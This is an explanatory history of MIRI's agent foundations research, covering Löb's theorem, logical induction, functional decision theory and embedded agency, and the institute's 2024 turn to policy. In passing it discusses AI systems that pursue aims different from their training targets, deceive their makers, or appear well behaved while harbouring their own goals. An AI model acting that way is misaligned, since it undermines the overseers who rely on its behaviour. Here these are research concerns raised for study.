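# MIRI's end to agent foundations research and its turn to campaigning for an international halt to AI development

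## What MIRI was and how its strategy changed before 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history, the staff treated the danger from AI as a technical problem and looked for a solution in mathematics and computer science. MIRI closed its mathematical research team in June 2024 and now campaigns for governments to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans.

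Three people have shaped MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky works on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and his writings drew many of the institute's later staff and supporters to the subject. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, wrote most of MIRI's mathematical research agenda, according to its *Our Team* page, and became executive director in June 2015. Malo Bourgon, an engineer by training, joined in 2012 and ran daily operations as chief operating officer. In 2023 Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. MIRI said the change partly reflected how the two already divided the work.

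### Superintelligence and the alignment problem

Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all mental tasks. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* uses a practical test, which is whether the AI can outdo humanity in every strategically important activity, including science, economic life and war. MIRI would not be surprised if such a system arrived within two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

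Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Greater capability makes this hard because a company that can correct a misbehaving chatbot may be unable to correct a system that can plan better than the company can.

MIRI's central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it will kill everyone. The argument starts from the fact that developers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line. They set up a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and run gradient descent, which changes the numbers little by little so that the network scores better on its training task. The resulting model works, but its developers cannot tell from the numbers why it works, so MIRI (2024) described such models as "grown".

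A high score in training also doesn't show what a system is aiming at. Soares (2018) compared this to evolution in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced human brains that want things that only tended to go along with spreading genes, and humans later invented birth control. Gradient descent could similarly produce a capable AI whose aims differ from the ones its developers trained it for. MIRI argues that if such an AI also outmatched humanity, it would kill people in pursuing its aims, and nobody could stop it.

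MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That estimate is the judgement of a few people, and the comparison with evolution is only an analogy. In 2018, Soares wrote that he was still confused about parts of the question, and that precisely naming the alignment problem was half the battle.

### From speeding up AI to aligning it

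MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of bringing about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that assumption after examining it, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to how to make such an AI share human values. Yudkowsky called this goal "Friendly AI"; the word "alignment" came more than a decade later.

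From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. LessWrong, an online community that still hosts much of the debate about AI risk, grew out of these posts. MIRI also co-founded and organised the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, with making the organisation more professional and improving its reputation among donors and AI researchers.

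In 2013, after selling the Summit, the institute took its present name and shifted its effort from public outreach to mathematics. Its new research programme, later known as agent foundations, was about what it means for an agent to reason, choose and trust when it is part of the world it acts on. MIRI published a first agenda for the programme in 2014, held workshops for researchers from other fields, and funded workshops run by groups elsewhere in the world.

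### The private engineering programme, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI opened another line of research, telling supporters that it would also keep pushing on its agent foundations agenda (MIRI 2017). Its leaders had seen money and results accumulate in the AI industry and had become more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. Soares added that only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the older work, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work, and that MIRI now had enough money to try both.

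The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician on the staff. Their most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with an optimisation method that was as broadly applicable but that people could understand and direct from the start. They also wanted to express parts of thinking in a form people could read, without returning to the older style of AI in which programmers wrote explicit rules. They planned software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computer environment. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) listed the Haskell developer Edward Kmett among its new research staff.

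Soares called the goal of this work "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but an ordinary student today can think about it clearly because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. He hoped for equally good concepts of optimisation and goals in time for the people who would build advanced AI. The work was not meant to compete with commercial AI, and he warned that the new methods would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon. He also said that the case for calling them progress rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. He was still confident, and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

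Outsiders could not check that confidence, because MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Under this policy most results stayed inside the organisation unless someone made an explicit decision to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares's main worry was that a real advance in understanding alignment might also help others to build more powerful AI. He set out two ways it could go:

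- The advance might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of computing with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number. It keeps track of errors and does nothing to make computers faster, so there is no harm in publishing it.
- The advance might resemble probability theory. Probability theory alone cannot classify a picture, but researchers leaned on it heavily when they developed machine learning.

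Nobody can tell in advance which of these a new idea will turn out to be, so Soares favoured long delays before release. He also reported that researchers who feared an idea might be dangerous to publish tended to avoid having it, and that they said they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get criticism from other scientists and to show donors what they were paying for.

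In the same statement, Soares explained why MIRI did not do outreach. He thought that most of the work people did out of concern about advanced AI already consisted of trying to influence or enlarge the field, and that MIRI's comparative advantage was in working directly on the core problems. MIRI had done public outreach before 2013, but as late as 2018 its leadership argued in print that others were better placed to do it.

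The programme lasted about two more years. In December 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He named three possible causes without choosing between them: MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was simply that hard, or the theory behind the project was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because progress was too slow. Soares believed that the field had a deadline, the arrival of AI as generally capable as a human, and that a project too slow to meet it should give way to something else.

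This is an unusually frank admission for a research organisation, but outsiders can learn little from it because neither the 2018 statement nor the 2020 one gives the technical details needed to tell which of the three explanations is right. The difference matters because another group might succeed with the same ideas if MIRI managed the project poorly, but nobody should try them again if the theory was wrong. Some staff, including Soares, still had hope in the theory, and a few tried to rescue parts of the work. Others moved to different experiments, and others left.

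### Two endings that are easy to confuse

Agent foundations research continued after the failure of 2020, though many accounts treat that failure as its end. It had run alongside the engineering programme throughout, and in the same announcement that reported the failure, MIRI named two theoretical projects as its most interesting public work of the year. Both were unrelated to the project that Soares was giving up on. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a framework for describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses one can consider.

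The private engineering push ended as MIRI's main effort in 2020 because its leaders had lost faith in the approach. The agent foundations team continued until June 2024, when MIRI closed it after deciding to put policy and communications ahead of all research. A belief that time was short contributed to both decisions, but in 2020 it led MIRI to look for better research. Bourgon's announcement contained no plan to turn to governments. It listed the options of housing a wider range of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying some of the old insights forward in another form.

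The confusion is understandable because Soares had presented the engineering work as an attack on the same problems from new angles, and he told readers who were unmoved by MIRI's mathematics that they would probably not care for the new work either. MIRI (2024) later wrote that it had begun to scale back its "alignment research program" in late 2020 and 2021, without distinguishing the engineering from the mathematics. The distinction still matters for judging the 2024 closure, since the failure of a secret attempt to replace gradient descent is poor evidence about the value of published mathematics on agency.

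### Regrouping, 2021 and 2022

For the next two years MIRI had no main programme. It supported its remaining research on a smaller scale, looked for more promising plans, published essays on why it thought the situation was so bad, and held long written dialogues with alignment researchers who disagreed with it. The leadership found no plan promising enough to commit the organisation to.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong whose title announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival was for practical purposes out of reach, so people working on the problem should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity in terms of the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. Each doubling of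 the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the first increase is only a tenth of a percentage point. Yudkowsky wanted to give people a reason to keep doing useful work when no single project could make survival likely. He also wanted to discourage them from responding to despair by pretending that a favourite plan would work because the alternative was unbearable, or by resorting to lies or extreme acts.

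The post's date and title made it hard to interpret. Some readers took it for an April Fools' joke, and others for an announcement that MIRI had given up. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, thought the part about a MIRI announcement might be a joke but most of the content was serious, since Yudkowsky had said much the same in the dialogues of late 2021. This is the better reading. The post's arithmetic favors continued effort, and MIRI went on supporting research after the post appeared.

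Ladish accepted the strategy but objected to the slogan. Dying with dignity usually means accepting death and no longer fighting it, and he found the phrase depressing. He preferred "playing to your outs", a card-game expression for working out which unlikely draws could still win the game and playing for one of them. One reader replied that, unlike a card player who knows what is left in the deck, nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, and that people who believe they have found the only one may act recklessly. Ladish conceded that the concern was legitimate but worried more about discouragement. He gave one example, a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail, and said he did not know how large the effect was.

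Ladish's list of things worth searching for included new alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers, and ways of governing AI that might give more time. MIRI had spent most of the previous two decades on the first two. It began to move towards governance in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT brought the risk of extinction into public debate.

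## What agent foundations research is and what it produced

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what reasoning, choice and trust are for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person or a program. MIRI's researchers in this field wrote definitions and proved theorems about idealised agents, and built no AI systems. They hoped their work would let people who later built very capable AI state exactly what their systems were meant to do and why they expected the systems to do it.

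Soares and Fallenstein set out the first agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make the agent accept correction, since its makers will make mistakes. Reliability raised the most questions that anyone could work on at the time. They divided reliability into four topics: how an agent models a world that contains it, how it chooses, how it handles uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and how it reasons about agents smarter than itself. The name "agent foundations" came later. MIRI retitled the paper in July 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

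Agent foundations research does not need an existing AI system to work on, unlike interpretability and the training of present models. Interpretability researchers examine the internal numbers of a trained neural network to try to work out what it has learned. Developers who train models change what a network does by changing what it gets rewarded for, for example by using human ratings of its answers. Two bodies of theory that entered AI safety later, natural abstractions and singular learning theory, are also distinct from agent foundations. Natural abstractions is John Wentworth's hypothesis that very different learners will settle on the same high-level concepts. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics due to Sumio Watanabe, describes how models such as neural networks learn. Both deal with what learning produces, whereas MIRI began from what an ideal agent should do. Some people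 use "agent foundations" for any theory of agency, but in the narrower sense it covers the 2014 agenda and the questions about embedded agents that grew out of it.

### The bet on definitions

The research assumes that nobody can make a system safe without first being able to define what it is supposed to do. Soares and Fallenstein supported this with an example from 2002, when two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A superintelligent system could find far stranger shortcuts, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Soares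 and Fallenstein concluded that its makers would also need to understand formally what problem the system solves and why they should expect the system to solve it.

MIRI's model for this kind of understanding was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while a chess position doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: search the tree of all possible moves and replies, and work backwards from the final positions. No computer can search the whole tree, but from Shannon's description programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Without it, they would have found it hard to justify confidence in any of those shortcuts. MIRI wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

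Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often come before theory, and claimed only that the order matters where mistakes can kill people. One weakness of the analogy is that chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning, which gave Shannon something definite to describe. It isn't obvious that intelligent action in the world can be described as compactly.

MIRI's researchers chose problems that they could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that were specific to alignment rather than to making AI more capable. They left out program verification, for instance, because a large community already worked on it. They also wanted problems that people could not safely hand over to AI. One was how to build an AI that has no reason to deceive its makers, because an AI that did have such reasons could not be trusted to work on it.

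### Löb's theorem and the trouble with trusting a successor

One of these problems is a good example of the research. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is one such theory. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It can now build a successor that is much cleverer but follows the same rule.

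The agent cannot decide by working out everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. The agent instead needs a general argument that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that whatever the successor does will therefore be safe.

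The difficulty is in the middle step. To use it, the agent has to prove in T, for every statement S about the safety of an action, that if T proves S, then S. In symbols this is □S → S, where □S means "T proves S". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this for a given S only if T already proves S itself:

□(□S → S) → □S

The proof is short:

1. Assume that T proves □S → S. By a standard technique for making sentences refer to themselves, construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then S".
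2. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves L, then S". T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. From these two, T proves S. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □L → □S.
3. Combine this with the assumption that □S → S. T now proves □L → S.
4. But □L → S is just what L amounts to. So T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L and □L → S, T proves S.

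The agent can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S" only for actions that it has already proved safe, and it didn't need a successor to find those. It can't prove this for the other actions, which are the reason for building a successor. If T proved it for every S, then by Löb's theorem T would prove every S, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So an agent that reasons in a consistent theory T cannot prove in T that T is trustworthy in general.

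The agent can get round this by reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that acts on proofs in T, but not one that acts on proofs in the stronger theory. Each successor therefore has to use a weaker theory than its parent. An agent that starts with ten such additions runs out after ten generations, but a self-improving AI might go through thousands, and its designers would want its reasoning to get stronger along the way. MIRI's researchers called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

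### Tiling agents

Research on this problem is called tiling. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that the word refers to an agent building a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another, in a repeating pattern. Abram Demski, a member of MIRI's agent foundations team, made tiling his main programme. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) asked when one intelligence can trust another. This includes when an AI will preserve its own safety-relevant properties if it can change them, and when people can justifiably trust an AI. When a reader asked whether tiling was much the same as accurate copying, Demski answered that an AI might keep its safety-relevant properties and change everything else, and that the hard part is trusting something one cannot predict in detail.

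The Löbian obstacle may be a product of the assumption that agents act only on proofs. Soares and Fallenstein considered this objection in 2014 and replied that many of the difficulties carry over to early attempts at a logic of probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is more hopeful. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason in probabilities. In the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if an agent at earlier moments trusts itself, in this sense, at later ones.

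Demski and colleagues proved several theorems about agents that follow updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. But because the calculation settles everything in advance, the agent never has to trust a later self, and they call the result unsatisfying.

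In another version, the agent chooses one response at a time, which is closer to how a real agent would work. The theorem then needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also judge the value of a choice before making it as accurately as it would afterwards, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice.

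A commenter on Demski's *seeking collaborators* suggested avoiding part of the difficulty by assuming that some level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. That might make it easier to prove that the AI has desirable properties, but the proof would hold only as long as the AI did not change that level.

### Logical induction

An agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs needs probabilities for mathematical statements, and ordinary probability theory cannot supply them. Let S be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If S is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of S as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating any digits of π. The theory assumes that reasoners know all the logical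 consequences of what they know, but no real reasoner does, including an agent that has to predict a smarter successor.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. It treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover keeps producing theorems. The traders are all the trading strategies that a computer can carry out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

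The criterion is that no such trader can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states the same criterion more briefly. The criterion is a weaker version of the one in an old argument for ordinary probability theory, by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that a rational person's beliefs should never allow a bookmaker to win money from them for certain. That argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical truth, whereas logical induction considers only bookmakers with limited time to think.

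The digits of π show how a belief follows from the criterion. Assume that a tenth of the digits are 7s and that no efficient method can predict which. If the price of "the nth digit is a 7" kept dropping to 8 cents or less as n grew, a trader could buy a share each time. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would make at least 2 cents a share on average, and its profit would grow without limit. The criterion forbids that, so the price must settle at 10 cents, the probability that a sensible person would give before doing the calculation.

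Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines more and more traders into one large trader and finds prices at which this trader has nothing to gain by trading. Such prices exist for any trader, provided its demands change smoothly with the price. Without this condition, a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy below 50 cents, pushing the price up, and sell above 50 cents, pushing it down.

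The paper lists seventeen properties that writers have wanted from a good reasoner about mathematics. The algorithm meets twelve of them. The researchers designed it for only two, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten follow from these. One of the ten is that the reasoner comes to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, a form of self-trust that formal proof cannot provide.

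This is mathematically the most complete of MIRI's results, but Garrabrant and colleagues write that the algorithm is not intended for practical use, that its running time is abysmal, and that nobody can compute how long it takes to reach sensible beliefs. It doesn't choose which questions to think about. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, which the theory of choice requires. The researchers suggested trying the idea with simple traders in a limited domain to see whether it learns logical patterns well, but left the experiment to others.

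### Functional decision theory

Philosophers have two standard theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should take the act that would cause the best outcome. Under evidential decision theory, it should take the act it would be happiest to learn it had taken. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, under which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome.

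They compare the theories on a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once safely in the city, an agent that follows causal decision theory won't pay because it has nothing to gain by paying, and an agent that follows evidential decision theory won't pay because it would be sorry to learn that it was $1,000 poorer. Both know this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. Each loses $990,000 on average. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays, because the driver's judgement depended on what its decision function would output, and it loses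 $10,990 on average.

An obvious objection is that the agent has already had the lift by the time it reaches the city, so paying wastes money. Causal decision theorists say that similar problems reward irrational people, and that this doesn't make the behaviour rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the rewards depend on predictions of what the agent will do, however it reasons, so any agent can earn them by predictably taking the rewarded action. They add that a causal decision theorist in the desert would gladly sign a binding contract to pay if offered one. The underlying disagreement is about whether the theory whose followers end up best off is therefore the most rational. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is, and the paper offers less to readers who don't.

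The formal difference between the theories is small. Causal decision theory uses a graph that shows what causes what. To evaluate an action, it sets the node for the agent's physical act to that action and lets only the effects change. Functional decision theory instead sets the node for the output of the agent's decision function. Everything that depends on this function then changes, including yesterday's accurate prediction of what the agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

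The theory needs to start from a graph of these logical connections, and nobody knows how to draw one. Researchers can derive causal graphs from observation and experiment using a well-developed theory due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but no such theory exists for logical graphs. It would have to explain what else would be different if a function had an output it logically cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

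Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested the theory from outside MIRI. He found that it did well in classical problems of game theory, and he built a simulated evolutionary environment in which followers of the three theories competed. The programmer of such a simulation decides in advance which agents' choices depend on one another, so the simulation cannot show how an agent would discover these connections for itself.

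### Embedded agency

By 2018 the team saw its separate problems as parts of a single one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a version of an illustrated series the pair had posted online the year before, introduces this problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, and she can alter herself, for better or worse.

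There is a good theory of agents like Alexei. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so it cannot be one of the things in the worlds it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei, and they divided the task into four subproblems:

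- **Decision theory** asks what it means for Emmy to choose the best action when she will in fact take only one, and this is just another fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models** are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world, which means that the true description of the world isn't among the hypotheses it can consider.
- **Robust delegation** is the problem of building a smarter successor that will not use its intelligence against its maker. The Löbian obstacle belongs here.
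- **Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. A thorough enough search for good solutions may turn up something that is itself an agent, with aims of its own and a reason to look well behaved.

In the paper's best-known example, a program gets a simple choice wrong because of Löb's theorem. The program can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

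It ought to take the $10. But let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the program will find it and take the $5. Then "I take the $10" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, including that the program gets nothing. So P is true. The program can follow this argument and prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and it takes the $5. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the program more certain to find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that making $10 the default is a bit of a cheat, and they go on to variants without it.

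*Embedded Agency* is a survey. It explains why familiar theories of rational choice fail when the agent is part of the world and shows that these failures are connected, but it proves no major new theorem and solves none of the four subproblems. Functional decision theory also leaves open the question of what would happen if the program took the $10, when it can prove that it won't.

### Finite factored sets

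Pearl's methods can often show from statistics alone which variables influenced which, and therefore which came first, but the variables have to be chosen beforehand. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom starts with the wrong variables, and an agent that has to make sense of the world from within isn't given any. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tried to infer order in time from only a finite set of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

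His main concept is a factorization, which breaks up a set of outcomes into independent features. Formally, it is a collection of factors, each a way of dividing the set into groups, such that choosing one group from each factor always leaves exactly one outcome in common. For example, the set {0, 1, 2, 3} has a factorization with two factors, one separating {0, 1} from {2, 3} and the other separating {0, 2} from {1, 3}. Any group from the first shares exactly one number with any group from the second. The set has four factorizations, including a trivial one whose only factor puts each number in its own group. One feature of the outcome comes before another if the factors that determine the first are among those that determine the second.

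A noisy telephone line shows how this can reveal which of two variables came first. Somebody sends a 1 in 80% of cases and a 0 otherwise, and the line flips one signal in ten. An observer sees many pairs of signals but doesn't know which of the two was sent. The two signals are correlated, and Pearl's standard methods cannot tell from a correlation between two variables which came first. But the observer can define a third variable, whether the two signals differ. This is independent of the signal sent, because the line flips 0s and 1s at the same rate. It is not independent of the signal received, because 31% of the received 0s had been flipped and only 3% of the received 1s had. So the data fit a factorization into "signal sent" and "flipped or not". The signal received depends on both factors and the signal sent on only one, so the signal sent came first. Pearl's methods, at least in their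 basic form, have no tools for a third variable that the other two completely determine.

Garrabrant defined a relation between features, called conditional orthogonality, that depends only on the factorization, not on probabilities. In his main theorem, he proved that features are conditionally orthogonal exactly when they are conditionally independent under every probability distribution on the factored set. Patterns of independence in data can therefore be evidence about the underlying factors.

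The theory covers only finite sets, and Garrabrant left infinite sets and the application to embedded agency for later work. Applying it by checking every factorization would also be hard, because a set of 12 outcomes has more than 13 million factorizations and a set of 16 has about 182 billion.

### How good the work was

The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made risks from advanced AI one of its priorities. It asked MIRI for its best results of the previous 18 months and received three finished papers, one draft and the then-unpublished result on logical induction. Two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the papers and the draft. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.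 Daniel Dewey, who ran its programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then discussed their impressions for a day.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one praised a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem-prover that reasons about itself. Open Philanthropy judged the output to be about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000, partly because of MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and Open Philanthropy's own doubts about the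 review.

Those doubts were reasonable. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. That prediction protects the work from criticism, but few people had the background to judge it. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most favourable. The review also missed most of what MIRI is now known for. MIRI had not written up logical induction and had asked for confidentiality, so no outside academic reviewed it. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation. The papers on functional decision theory, embedded agency and finite factored sets did not exist yet. The review is good evidence about MIRI's output in 2015 and early 2016 but much weaker evidence about the whole programme.

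Its most lasting criticism, on which the advisers strongly agreed, was that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. AI has since developed that way. A trained network has no list of axioms or decision procedure that its makers wrote down. A theorem about agents that act only on proofs doesn't show how to train a network to be like such an agent, or how to check whether it is.

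This criticism is largely correct about the work's direct usefulness, since none of the four main results comes with a method for training or testing a network. MIRI always argued that the theory describes problems any sufficiently capable agent will face, however people build it. That argument is most convincing for subsystem alignment, because training a network is a search through a vast space of possible programs, and Demski and Garrabrant warned, without offering a remedy, that such a search could produce an agent with aims of its own.

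One MIRI employee judged the work more generously. Giving a personal opinion to possible donors who had asked which projects had succeeded, the employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee offered no figures to support this, but was also willing to criticize MIRI, saying that its research push of 2020 and 2021 had led to essentially nothing. The employee was also applying a different test from Open Philanthropy's. The donors had asked for evidence that MIRI's projects achieved their goals, and ideas can shape how researchers talk about agents without doing much to reduce the danger from AI.

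## How the research team and grants were ended, and where the researchers went

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. In the previous eight months, MIRI had said publicly three times that its technical research would continue. Each time it ranked research below public communication, but it did not warn that the team might close.

### October 2023 to August 2024

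MIRI tried out Bourgon as its head from February 2023, made the change official in June and announced it in October. In the announcement, MIRI (2023) wrote that it was still supporting technical research programmes but that this was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Soares added that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. Growing awareness of AI had since opened new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them.

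MIRI also said that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical directions were most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund research of his own choice, on top of the research MIRI funded as an organisation. A line of research therefore had much better prospects if one of the three believed in it. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the agent foundations team, so its position was weak once both lost hope in this kind of work.

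Bourgon's strategy update of 4 January 2024 gave MIRI three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. For research, MIRI (2024) promised to "continue to invest in a portfolio of research", including technical alignment research. Bourgon thought that policy and communications would probably rank higher than research, but wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team. MIRI had not prioritised growing the agent foundations team for some time. According to a footnote, the team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to enlarge it.

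Lisa Thiergart, who had joined as research manager in 2023, dissented in another footnote. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more experimental researchers and to aim its arguments at scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. She also suggested that MIRI use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks to support regulation, which would have given the mathematicians a place in the new strategy.

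In April, Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications staff, wrote MIRI's first newsletter since July 2022. He repeated that MIRI was continuing to support technical research programmes. He also announced a new team for technical governance, which is research on how governments could monitor and enforce rules about AI. The team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year.

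MIRI was probably already discussing the future of the agent foundations team by then. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted in August, that the decision process had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and job hunting had taken more of it later. Stewart's April statement was true, since the team still worked for MIRI and some other alignment research continued after it left, but it would have given the wrong impression to a donor who cared about agent foundations.

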